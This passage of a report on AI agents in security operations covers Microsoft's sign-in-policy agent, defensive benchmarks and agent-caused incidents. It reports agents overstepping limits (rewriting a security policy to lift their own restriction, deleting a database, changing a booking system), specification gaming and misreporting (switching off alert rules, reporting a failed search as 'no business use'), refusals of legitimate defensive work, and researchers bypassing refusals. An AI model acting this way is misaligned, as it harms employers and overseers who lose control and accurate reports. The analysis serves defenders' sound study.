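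**Denying an agent write access to audit logs** stops it, or whoever controls it, from erasing the evidence of what it did. This would also have protected the firewall logs in the patching scenario. The agent's actions still need to appear in the logs, so another system has to record them. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. A company should require the same approval for changes to how long it keeps logs, since cutting that period from a year to a day destroys most of the evidence too.

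The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out nearly all the write access in the table above. But companies are already connecting agents to these controls, so the limits that products set also matter.

### Microsoft's agent for sign-in policies

Microsoft's optimization agent for Conditional Access, the system of sign-in policies in Entra ID, checks those policies for gaps. The agent's published permissions follow several of the agencies' recommendations, though some optional features are less strict.

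Microsoft requires the Security Administrator role to configure the agent and at least the Conditional Access Administrator role to use it. Employees with the Security Reader or Global Reader role can see the agent's suggestions but cannot act on them.

Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists eleven permissions for the agent itself. Ten let it read data, including audit logs, users, group memberships, administrator roles and existing policies. The eleventh lets it create sign-in policies in report-only mode, so Entra ID doesn't enforce them. None lets the agent turn on a policy, disable an account or change its own rights. An attacker who stole the agent's credentials could do little direct damage with these permissions, but could learn who the administrators are and which of them the policies leave unprotected.

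The agent used to run as a particular user. During an early preview, Microsoft told customers not to set it up with an account whose administrator role had to be activated for each use, because the agent might fail to authenticate without standing permissions. Customers who followed this advice had to use an account with permanent rights, which is the opposite of what the six agencies recommend. New installations now use a separate agent identity. Existing customers can switch to one but can't reverse the change.

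Microsoft has also reduced what the agent does on its own. According to older documentation, the agent could create report-only policies by default, but an administrator now has to turn this ability on. An earlier version of the rollout feature could extend a new policy to more groups on a schedule. In the later version, described in Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, an administrator starts each phase.

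| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Scan users, applications and policies, and suggest changes | The agent, every 24 hours |
| Create a policy in report-only mode | An administrator by default; the agent if an administrator has allowed it |
| Turn on a new policy | An administrator |
| Change an existing policy | An administrator approves, and the agent can then make the edit |
| Extend a new policy to the next group | An administrator |
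| Stop a rollout that blocks too many sign-ins | The software, automatically |
| Move users through a passkey campaign | The agent, once an administrator has started the campaign |

If a new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase, the automatic stop returns it to report-only mode. The rollout has five phases and starts with small groups that the policy is unlikely to disrupt, so the first mistakes should affect few people. But 10% is a high limit in a large company. If 10,000 employees each sign in once a day, a policy could block 1,000 of them daily without triggering the stop.

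The stop also catches only policies that are too strict. Administrators can give the agent standing instructions, such as excluding a particular user from every policy. Companies need such exclusions for emergency accounts, which must work when other access fails. A mistaken exclusion leaves an account less protected without blocking anyone, so the 10% limit would not detect it, and the administrator who approves the policy has to notice it.

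A preview feature moves approval outside Entra ID by connecting the agent to ServiceNow, a system that many companies use to track IT changes. Each suggestion becomes a change request, and Microsoft says the agent can make the change automatically once someone approves the request. Unless the company restricts who may approve these requests, an employee with no authority over sign-in policies could authorise a change to one, which would be another case of the confused deputy problem. It is also unclear from Microsoft's settings page which identity makes the edit, since none of the eleven permissions covers changes to an existing policy.

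Microsoft's *Deploy passkey adoption campaigns with the Conditional Access Optimization Agent (Preview)* describes another preview feature, the one that gives the agent the most freedom. A passkey is a sign-in credential that, unlike a password, can't be typed into a fake website. Once an administrator starts a campaign, the agent checks progress every day, sends reminders and adds users who are ready to a group whose policy requires phishing-resistant sign-in. The policy starts in report-only mode, but after an administrator turns it on, it would apparently apply to anyone the agent adds to the group without a new approval.

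By default, these campaigns target administrators, the people who would have to fix a mistake. Microsoft recommends excluding emergency accounts. An administrator can pause a campaign, but pausing doesn't reverse what the agent has already done.

Microsoft's newer Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which entered preview in November, is more cautious. Microsoft (2026) says an administrator must approve any new policy for users the agent finds unprotected against attacks the company has already faced. The new policy starts in report-only mode, and policies the customer has already created stay unchanged.

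Another of Microsoft's identity agents, the Application Lifecycle Management Agent, is also in preview but has broader write access. Microsoft says its role covers creating and disabling applications. If it disabled the payroll application by mistake, nobody could use payroll until an administrator restored it, whereas a mistaken report-only policy wouldn't block anyone.

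## How well agents investigate and respond in tests

How much access an agent should have depends partly on how often it is right. Researchers have measured agents' performance on three tasks: judging and investigating alerts, hunting for attacks in raw logs without an alert, and choosing response actions in a simulated network. Results differ widely between tasks, even for the same model. GPT-5 judged 98% of alerts correctly in one 2026 test. In another, where it had only raw logs, it found fewer than half of the malicious events in each category of attack.

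### Judging and investigating alerts

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested models on the work of a junior analyst. For triage they used 135 network alerts, 55 from real attacks and 80 false alarms. Each alert came with a recording of the traffic, and the model had to decide which kind it was. The results from March 2026 cover four models:

| Model | Real attacks recognised (of 55) | False alarms dismissed (of 80) |
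|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 made no errors on the 80 false alarms, but a sample that small is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%. At that rate, analysts at a company that receives a thousand false alarms and ten real alerts a day would still see 40 false alarms alongside the real ones, far fewer than a thousand. The three missed attacks are more worrying, because an agent that closes a real alert may end the investigation. The alerts also came from two public collections of recorded traffic, so some of the material may have been in the models' training data.

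The second part of the test covered full investigations. Jajodia and colleagues took 25 incidents from platforms that train security analysts, with 229 questions such as "Which address scanned the network?" They reworded questions that gave away part of the answer, so a model first had to establish whether a scan had happened. Eleven models repeatedly planned a step, ran forensic tools and summarised the output.

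Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, but answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged 58% and solved three. An incident has about nine questions, so a model that gets most of them right will still usually make at least one mistake. One mistake can also cause others, since a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic can't answer the later questions about what the PDF did. Such dependencies were the most common cause of failure for both leading models.

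GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% of the questions and answered about 15% wrongly. In a security operations center (SOC), a wrong answer is usually worse than giving up, because a person will take over an abandoned case but may trust a finished one.

Solutions to many training exercises are online, so the models could have memorised some answers. To check, Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 20 questions from exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 correctly. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of its score, though the new exercises were mostly easy.

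Models raise more false alarms when they read long stretches of low-level logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditBench, which is built from 51 scenarios. Some were recorded on the researchers' own virtual machines, and others came from a public military research dataset. The logs list every file a program opens and every connection it makes. The researchers split the logs into pieces, usually of 400 lines, and had five models judge each piece without tools.

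On the public data, all five models recognised all five attacks in the triage task. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also called 116 of 145 harmless pieces of data malicious, and GPT-5 mislabelled 12. The harmless scenarios averaged more than fourteen pieces each and lasted a minute or less, so even GPT-5's 8% error rate meant more than one false alarm per scenario on average. The models tended to flag odd file names and bursts of activity, which are common on healthy computers.

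On two other AuditBench tasks, GPT-5 found both cases of data theft in the public data without a false alarm, but only one of 19 cases in which the attacker moved to another machine. The best model at the latter task, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found seven. Smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones, and a change of prompt could help one model and hurt another. Anand and colleagues therefore caution against using their benchmark to rank models.

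*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) more closely resembles an agent's work in a SIEM. Agents queried 57 tables of logs from Microsoft Sentinel and related services to answer questions about an attack, such as which account an intruder used next. The best model in July 2025 earned a reward of 0.606, leaving considerable room for improvement.

### Hunting without an alert

An alert gives an agent a computer, account or time to examine first. Threat hunters have no alert, so they have to find that starting point themselves.

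*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested agents in April on recordings of 105 attack procedures, combined into 26 simulated campaigns. In each campaign, the agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no hints. It could search the database as often as its run allowed, and had to report the exact time of each malicious event. The benchmark used ordinary detection rules to determine the correct answers.

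The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attack, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Chona and colleagues describe this as the minimum for unsupervised use. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least half of the events in 5 of 13 categories, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't do so in any.

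The 3.8% figure probably understates how useful the model would be to a SOC. An attack can generate hundreds of malicious events, and a human hunter who found three of them on the right computer would have enough evidence to raise the alarm. Missing whole categories of malicious events is more serious, because an agent that finds the stolen password but not the move to a second machine may leave the attacker inside the network.

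A week later, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) reported a much higher number for the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, but it found an average of 46% of the evidence per category. Part of the difference may come from averaging by category, since a week is too short for this to be progress. Suppose a model finds 9 of 10 malicious events in one category and 20 of 1,000 in another. Its average is 46% per category, but it has found less than 3% of all events.

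The tests may also have differed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes agents that received a threat briefing at the start, whereas Chona and colleagues' agents received no hints. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that the larger run also included the newer Claude Opus 4.7. It did no better than its predecessor, and no model passed.

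Kumar runs Simbian, which sells AI for security operations and has a commercial interest in showing that models fail without additional software. He told Williams that Simbian's system achieves 95% accuracy at customers' sites. That figure can't be compared with the 3.8% or the 46% because it doesn't come from the same test and scoring. Simbian's earlier test, in June 2025, was of alert investigation, and every model completed 61% to 67% of the tasks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*. The contrast suggests that having an alert to investigate helps models a great deal, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

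Cost also matters in threat hunting because new logs arrive continuously. Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as many malicious events as Gemini 3 Flash but cost roughly a hundred times as much.

### Investigating and repairing a compromised server

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, tested what agents do after an attacker has succeeded. The researchers broke into ten servers and copied their disks. They designed the attacks so that only 30–40% of the attacker's actions would raise an alert and the rest would leave less obvious traces, such as a changed settings file. Each of 23 models received a disk copy, the alerts and security scan results, and had to explain the attack and write a plan to repair the server.

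The test had 280 checkpoints. For detection, a model could earn three points at each checkpoint by finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause. For planning, it could earn two points with a repair that was both correct and complete. Three AI models graded the reports, and the researchers averaged their marks. These are some of the results from July 2026:

| Model | Detection | Repair plan |
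|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

No model found and fixed everything on any of the servers. On average, the models scored 75% for detecting malicious files, programs and network addresses, but 59% for persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an attacker return after a restart or a clean-up. A conventional scan did far worse, scoring 44% and 2%.

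The repair plans usually began well, by stopping a malicious program or deleting a file. Many left out less obvious steps, such as replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection or checking that the company's own service still worked. After an incomplete repair, the SOC may close the case while the attacker still has a way in.

Claude Opus 4.7 came first on averages that cover only nine of the ten servers. In every attempt, it refused to investigate the tenth, which contained a self-spreading malicious software package. If those refusals counted as zero, its scores would fall to about 71% and 59%, and it would lose the lead. GPT-5 also declined some of Jajodia and colleagues' scenarios as policy violations, until the researchers used a known technique to get round the refusals. Safeguards against misuse can therefore stop an agent from doing legitimate defensive work, and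 a SOC would want to find such refusals before an incident.

The grading also has weaknesses. All three judges were models that also took the test, and several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Favouritism by the judges probably didn't decide the ranking, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was a judge and still finished near the bottom. A larger limitation is that the judges only read the repair plans, so a command that looked right to them could still fail on a running server.

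Scores in SecRespond generally rose from one version of a model to the next. Claude Opus's detection score, for example, rose from 69.5% in version 4.5 to 79.0% in version 4.7. Developers have released stronger models since July, so these results may underestimate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

### SOC-bench and the coordinated incident

SecRespond covers one server after an attack has finished. In a large incident, a SOC has to investigate many computers while the attack continues, and what one analyst learns changes what another should do. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose a benchmark for this situation, SOC-bench. They base it on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and divide the response into five tasks:

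- **Fox** is to recognise early that scattered events belong to one large attack.
- **Goat** is to work out what happened to the company's files.
- **Mouse** is to determine what data the attacker stole.
- **Tiger** is to identify the likely attacker and its methods.
- **Panda** is to recommend ways to contain the attack.

Earlier defensive benchmarks mostly tested such tasks separately. In SOC-bench the tasks depend on one another, and the agents have to discover how without hints and share the information themselves, with people acting only as supervisors. For instance, if agents working on the Fox task find out which computers the attacker has reached, those working on Panda can recommend isolating those computers first.

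SOC-bench also reproduces some of the confusion of an incident. Alerts can be late or false, useful logs may be missing, and employees' complaints about files they can't open arrive after the first technical signs. In Fox, the agents must give a new assessment at each stage, such as every 30 minutes, and cite specific log entries. An agent that waits for the complaints will have better evidence but may be too late to stop the encryption.

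In SOC-bench, Cai and colleagues grade only the results, so agents are free to work differently from human analysts. This is sensible for comparing agents, but an agent could reach the right answer by luck or from memory. The Colonial Pipeline attack is famous, so a model's training data may describe how it unfolded. SOC-bench is also still a conceptual design and covers only one type of attack.

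### Defending a simulated network

In the CAGE challenges, unlike in the tests above, a defender's actions change what happens next. TTCP, a defence research programme of five countries, runs these competitions in a simulator where one program attacks a network and another defends it. Most entrants have trained their defenders by reinforcement learning, through repeated play.

CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 simulate a network of 13 computers. The attacker starts on an employee's machine and tries to reach the computers that run the organisation's operations. At each of 100 steps, the defender sees incomplete alerts and can examine a computer, remove malicious software, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. The defender loses points for disrupting services unnecessarily and for every compromised computer, with more points lost for more important computers. Scores are therefore usually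 negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, used a language model to train a defender for these two challenges. They kept the model out of the finished system because it would respond too slowly and introduce security risks of its own. During training, their software recorded when the attack spread to another computer and periodically described the worst recent cases to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommended an action for each affected machine. The defender received a small bonus if it chose that action in a similar situation.

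They compared the result with a defender that trained in the same way but without the bonuses. One simulated attacker headed directly for the operational server, and the other explored the network first. The average scores at the end of training, from October 2026, were:

| Challenge and attacker | Without the model's advice | With the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct | −25.9 | −22.3 |
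| CAGE 1, exploring | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, direct | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, exploring | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice helped in all four cases, though only slightly in the last. Its clearest benefit was faster learning. A third of the way through training on CAGE 2, the advised defender scored −61.3 against the direct attacker, while the unadvised one scored −89.7. Some of the improvement could have come from a simple rule in the software rather than from the model, because the software rewarded the defender for restoring a newly compromised computer when the model gave no advice about it.

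CAGE 4 is larger and has a team of defending programs, which lose points when simulated employees can't work, services become unreachable or the attacker does damage. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), a November audit of the challenge, found that the scores also reflect some less relevant things.

The CAGE 4 simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a computer, although this penalty isn't in the published scoring tables. It deducts the point even when the defending program is still busy with an earlier action and the simulator silently discards the order. The standard information given to defenders doesn't include whether they are busy. The two leading defenders with public code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, check this elsewhere in the simulator and wait until the earlier action finishes.

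When the researchers switched off this check in H-MARL, its score fell by 146 points, which more than doubled its losses. It still carried out exactly the same actions on the network, and the whole drop came from penalties for orders that had no effect. A language-model agent that relied on the standard information could lose points in the same way, and readers might wrongly conclude that it defended the network badly.

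The penalty for restoring computers also explains most of the gap between the two leading defenders. H-MARL scored about 51 points better than KEEP in the audit, and 40 of those points came from H-MARL ordering fewer restores. The penalty is reasonable because restoring a computer interrupts someone's work, but users of the benchmark need to know that it exists.

Chance also affects the scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the scores of two identical copies differed by up to 15 points over the same 100 rounds. First and second place on the official leaderboard were less than 5 points apart. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables that compare defenders and found that none gave all the details needed for a fair comparison. Their findings apply only to CAGE 4, so they don't undermine Martinez and colleagues' results on the earlier challenges.

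### From tests to live networks

Most of these tests are easier than real work in at least one respect. The questions in Jajodia and colleagues' test guided the investigation, and all the necessary evidence was available. AuditBench's scenarios lasted minutes, while a real intrusion can continue for weeks. None of the attackers in those scenarios tried to deceive the model.

The attackers in CAGE follow a script, and a different script can change the result greatly. Rice and colleagues scripted an attacker that moved faster and concentrated on doing damage. Against it, KEEP's average score dropped from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. A good score against one simulated attacker is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do against another, and even weaker evidence of how it would do against a person who adapts to the defence.

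In other ways, the tests may underestimate commercial agents. They mostly use a general-purpose model with basic software around it, whereas a product can include prepared queries and information about the customer's network. Such additions can matter a lot. GPT-5's score on network investigations rose from 75% to 88% when Jajodia and colleagues gave it one question at a time instead of the whole list. Vectra AI points out that no benchmark yet compares the products companies can buy.

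Security vendors have also criticised the tests. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises CyberSOCEval, a benchmark from Meta, for using multiple-choice questions when analysts must decide which logs to find and when to stop. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, argues that a test should check whether an agent ran its queries, because a model can write a convincing report without looking at the data. Both companies sell competing products, but the criticisms are sound.

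To judge whether an agent is good enough, a SOC also needs to know how well people do the same work. Vectra AI describes a test, SIR-Bench, in which an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The stated rates for experienced analysts working under time pressure were 85–90% and 70–80%. However, the agent's developers ran the test, it covered one type of cloud log, and it is unclear whether any analysts worked through the same 794 cases.

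A fairer experiment would compare the accuracy and speed of analysts with and without AI on similar cases. Anand and colleagues cite two studies of AI assistance in incident response, one by Kramer and colleagues and one by Jones and colleagues. According to Anand and colleagues' summary, AI helped analysts but had limitations that depended on the model and the stage of the response.

Reports from working SOCs are mixed. In the survey for Prophet Security, 30% of teams running AI said it agreed with their experienced analysts at least 90% of the time, according to Vectra AI. Another 44% put agreement at 70–89%, and 22% put it at 50–69%. These are the teams' own estimates, and when an agent and an analyst disagree, the analyst may be wrong. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45%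 a year earlier. The increase could mean that the tools disappointed people or that more people had used them.

A SOC can get better evidence by running an agent on the SOC's own alerts, without permission to act, and comparing the agent's verdicts with those of senior analysts. Vectra AI also recommends giving the agent the same alert more than once. Jajodia and colleagues found that models didn't always use the same commands, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and that one wrong command could change the outcome of an investigation.

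## Harmful changes made without an attacker

An agent can damage a network even when nobody is attacking it, its instructions are legitimate and its access is valid, because the commands it uses for defence are disruptive by design. For example, an identity system will carry out a command to disable an account whether it locks out an intruder or an employee.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, and its count can't show how often agents fail. The best-documented cases involve office assistants and coding agents, not security tools. But a security agent could make the same mistakes and would often have more power to disrupt other people's work.

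### Wrong targets and overly broad rules

An agent may act on the wrong target because the records that identify computers and people are out of date. Suppose a company moves its payroll system to a former test server and nobody updates the inventory. When an alert arrives, the agent looks up the server, sees it listed as a test machine and isolates it at once, since isolating a test machine normally disrupts very little. This stops payroll, even though the agent's reasoning was sound. Network addresses cause similar trouble because many offices reassign them automatically. The address that an infected laptop had at nine o'clock may belong to another laptop by noon, so an agent working through old alerts could isolate the wrong one.

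People make these mistakes too, but they work slowly enough that they or a colleague may notice in time. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, 2026). *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that had access to a production server and deleted a finished season of television.

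Overly broad rules have a different cause. An agent has to generalise from a few examples of an attack, and a broad rule is the safer guess if the only aim is to stop the attack. If three hostile addresses fall in the same range of 65,536, the agent might block the whole range. If that range belongs to a mobile phone operator, the rule would also cut off sales staff who connect from their phones. The attack stops, so an agent that checks only for further attacks will conclude that the rule worked.

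A rule can also permit too much, as when an agent tells the EDR software to ignore a whole folder because one program in it triggers false alarms. This mistake will probably last longer than the blocked range, because the sales staff will complain about the block within minutes, while missing alerts don't prompt complaints.

### Missing business context

Telemetry records what a computer does but not why the business needs it. An agent that detects a finance server sending an unusually large file to an outside address might block the connection, even though the file contains accounts that the auditors are waiting for. The reason for the transfer may exist only in an email or in an employee's memory, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily find it.

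A series of outages in November 2026 showed how much harm changes made without enough context can do, although people, not agents, made these changes. AI models had found so many software flaws that IT teams were rushing to patch them before attackers could use them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to outages at several banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. Officials said the outages did not result from a coordinated cyberattack.

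Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that an AI model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else a fix will break. "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches," he said. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance was more concerned about the volume of updates, since staff don't always have time to test every one. Bank of America had already hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patching.

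An agent that installed patches itself would ease the staff shortage, but it would still lack information about which systems depend on the software it was changing, so it could cause the same outages faster. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while the company tests the fix. Steinhauer compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse.

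### Harmful shortcuts

An agent can also meet its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. This improves uptime by a few minutes for each restart avoided, but the system accumulates weaknesses that attackers know how to exploit. Researchers call this specification gaming. It happens because the stated goal leaves out something people take for granted, in this case that the system should also stay secure.

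SOCs set goals with the same flaw. An agent told to reduce the number of open alerts could switch off the detection rules that produce most of them. The survey for Prophet Security suggested that some understaffed teams already do this, but those teams know which rules they have switched off. An agent could switch off dozens and report only that the backlog had shrunk.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case that ABC News had reported the day before, in which a user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't approved and the assistant couldn't reverse.

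George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described a more serious case at the RSAC conference in San Francisco on 24 March 2026 (VentureBeat, 2026). An AI agent belonging to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company was trying to fix a problem but lacked the necessary permissions, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident.

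This account comes from a security vendor whose products track what agents do, and outsiders can't check it because Kurtz didn't name the company. The agent was also not a security tool. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) reports a slightly different version, in which a company gave an agent its security policy and the agent rewrote it to get around the guardrails. According to RSAC's programme, Kurtz also used the talk to present a framework for governing agents, which gave him a reason to choose alarming examples.

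Still, the case is plausible, and the mechanism matters more than the identity of the company. The agent lacked permission for its task but had permission to edit the rule that blocked it. Neither outlet explains why, though the agent may have inherited that permission from the chief executive's account. VentureBeat later noted that the agent's credential was valid and its access authorised. Identity checks therefore could not catch the problem, because they establish who is making a change but not whether the change is sensible. OpenAI says in its guidance that authorisation controls must remain effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, and a restriction that the agent can remove does not meet that requirement.

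### Errors that spread to people and other agents

An agent that cannot change anything itself can still cause harm if someone acts on its mistakes. This happened at Meta in March 2026, as The Information first reported. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) explains that the agent's answer was meant only for the engineer. The agent posted it publicly on the forum without asking for approval.

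A Meta employee followed incorrect advice from an AI agent, which gave staff access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

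Clayton pointed out that the agent had only answered a question, and that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". This is true but not very reassuring. The post carried a disclaimer that a bot had written it, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. Many SOCs also have an agent recommend actions and a person carry them out, which protects the company only if the person can tell when a recommendation is wrong.

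Other agents may be even less likely to question a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that one agent's invented output can spread when other agents accept it as true. In their scenario, a small flaw in coordination makes a group of agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand each other vague tasks. The extra messages overload the system, some tasks fail, and agents fill the gaps with false information. In a SOC, an investigating agent whose search timed out might report "no business use found" for a server instead of reporting that the search had failed. A response agent, unable to tell from this report that the search had failed, might then shut the server down.

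Kurtz's keynote described a related case at another unnamed Fortune 50 company, where 100 agents shared a Slack channel. One agent posted about a defect it had found in some code, and another fixed it. VentureBeat doesn't report any damage, so the fix may have been correct, but no person approved the handover, and the team learned of the change only afterwards.

### Why teams of agents check less

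Adding agents may not reduce such errors, even though each could catch the others' mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often did worse than a single agent, mainly on software tasks. In one task, the agents received 400 patient records and had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the finished program on another 100 records.

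The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The program could not meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model and couldn't message one another. In a second task, agents arranged in the same way built a program that recommends news articles, with a limit on misinformation and a target for views. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table gives the difference in average safety score, which was the share of sepsis cases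 caught in one task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the other.

| Model | Sepsis: team compared with single agent | News: team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −15 points |

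Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the study, but its team fell furthest behind on sepsis and least far behind on news. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent or by testing the team on another task.

To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. On average, an agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of ordinary team runs. Each coding agent had its own part to finish, and none was responsible for checking the whole program. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long observed it in groups of people who witness an emergency.

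Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on sepsis. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing shrank the difference to 4 points. On news, the same adjustment only reduced the difference from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap. The adjustment also can't prove causation, because the researchers observed these three behaviours but didn't control them.

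The researchers tried giving the agents a group chat and having them review one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, but these remedies didn't work reliably. Two measures worked better. The researchers made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it edit any file, and they had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these measures raised the average sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team, enough to overtake the single agent. On news, they recovered about 8 of the 12 points.

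The study covered only Claude models and no security work. Its goals could not all be met at once, and teams that missed more sepsis cases generally saved more money, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different trade-off between safety and savings. Security teams face a similar trade-off between stopping an attacker and keeping the business running. One agent might tighten a sign-in policy while another blocks a range of addresses, and each change could pass its own review even if together they locked out the night shift. The results suggest explicitly assigning one agent to check whether people can still work after all the changes, and giving it the authority to reverse them.

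### Losing the agent when it is needed

A SOC that relies on an agent can also suffer harm when the agent stops working. The most direct cause would be an outage at the company that provides the model, though there appears to be no published case of a SOC losing its agent this way during an attack. Most agents also need an internet connection, because their model runs on the provider's computers. If the SOC cuts that connection to contain an attack, it may disable its own agent. An agent could also stop halfway through a response, after disabling an account but before revoking the tokens that keep the attacker signed in.

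Governments can also interrupt access to models. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after receiving reports that people could bypass Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks.

A model update can change an agent's behaviour even though the agent still appears to work. No documented SOC failure seems to have come from an update, but test results show how one could. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate one of the SecRespond servers, which could surprise a SOC that upgraded from version 4.6 without repeating its own tests. Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis results suggest that a team of agents could also change in ways that single-agent tests would miss.

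Refusals are the best-documented form of this problem. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible. The defenders wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

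The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the team did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

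Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refused legitimate defensive requests. They analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models dated from 2024:

| Model or task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
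| Strengthening a system's defences (all models) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software (all models) | 34.3% |
| Analysing logs (all models) | 0% |

These rates include vague or evasive answers as well as refusals, and current models may behave quite differently. The zero rate for log analysis did not match Hugging Face's experience two years later, probably because the company's log contained so many working attack commands.

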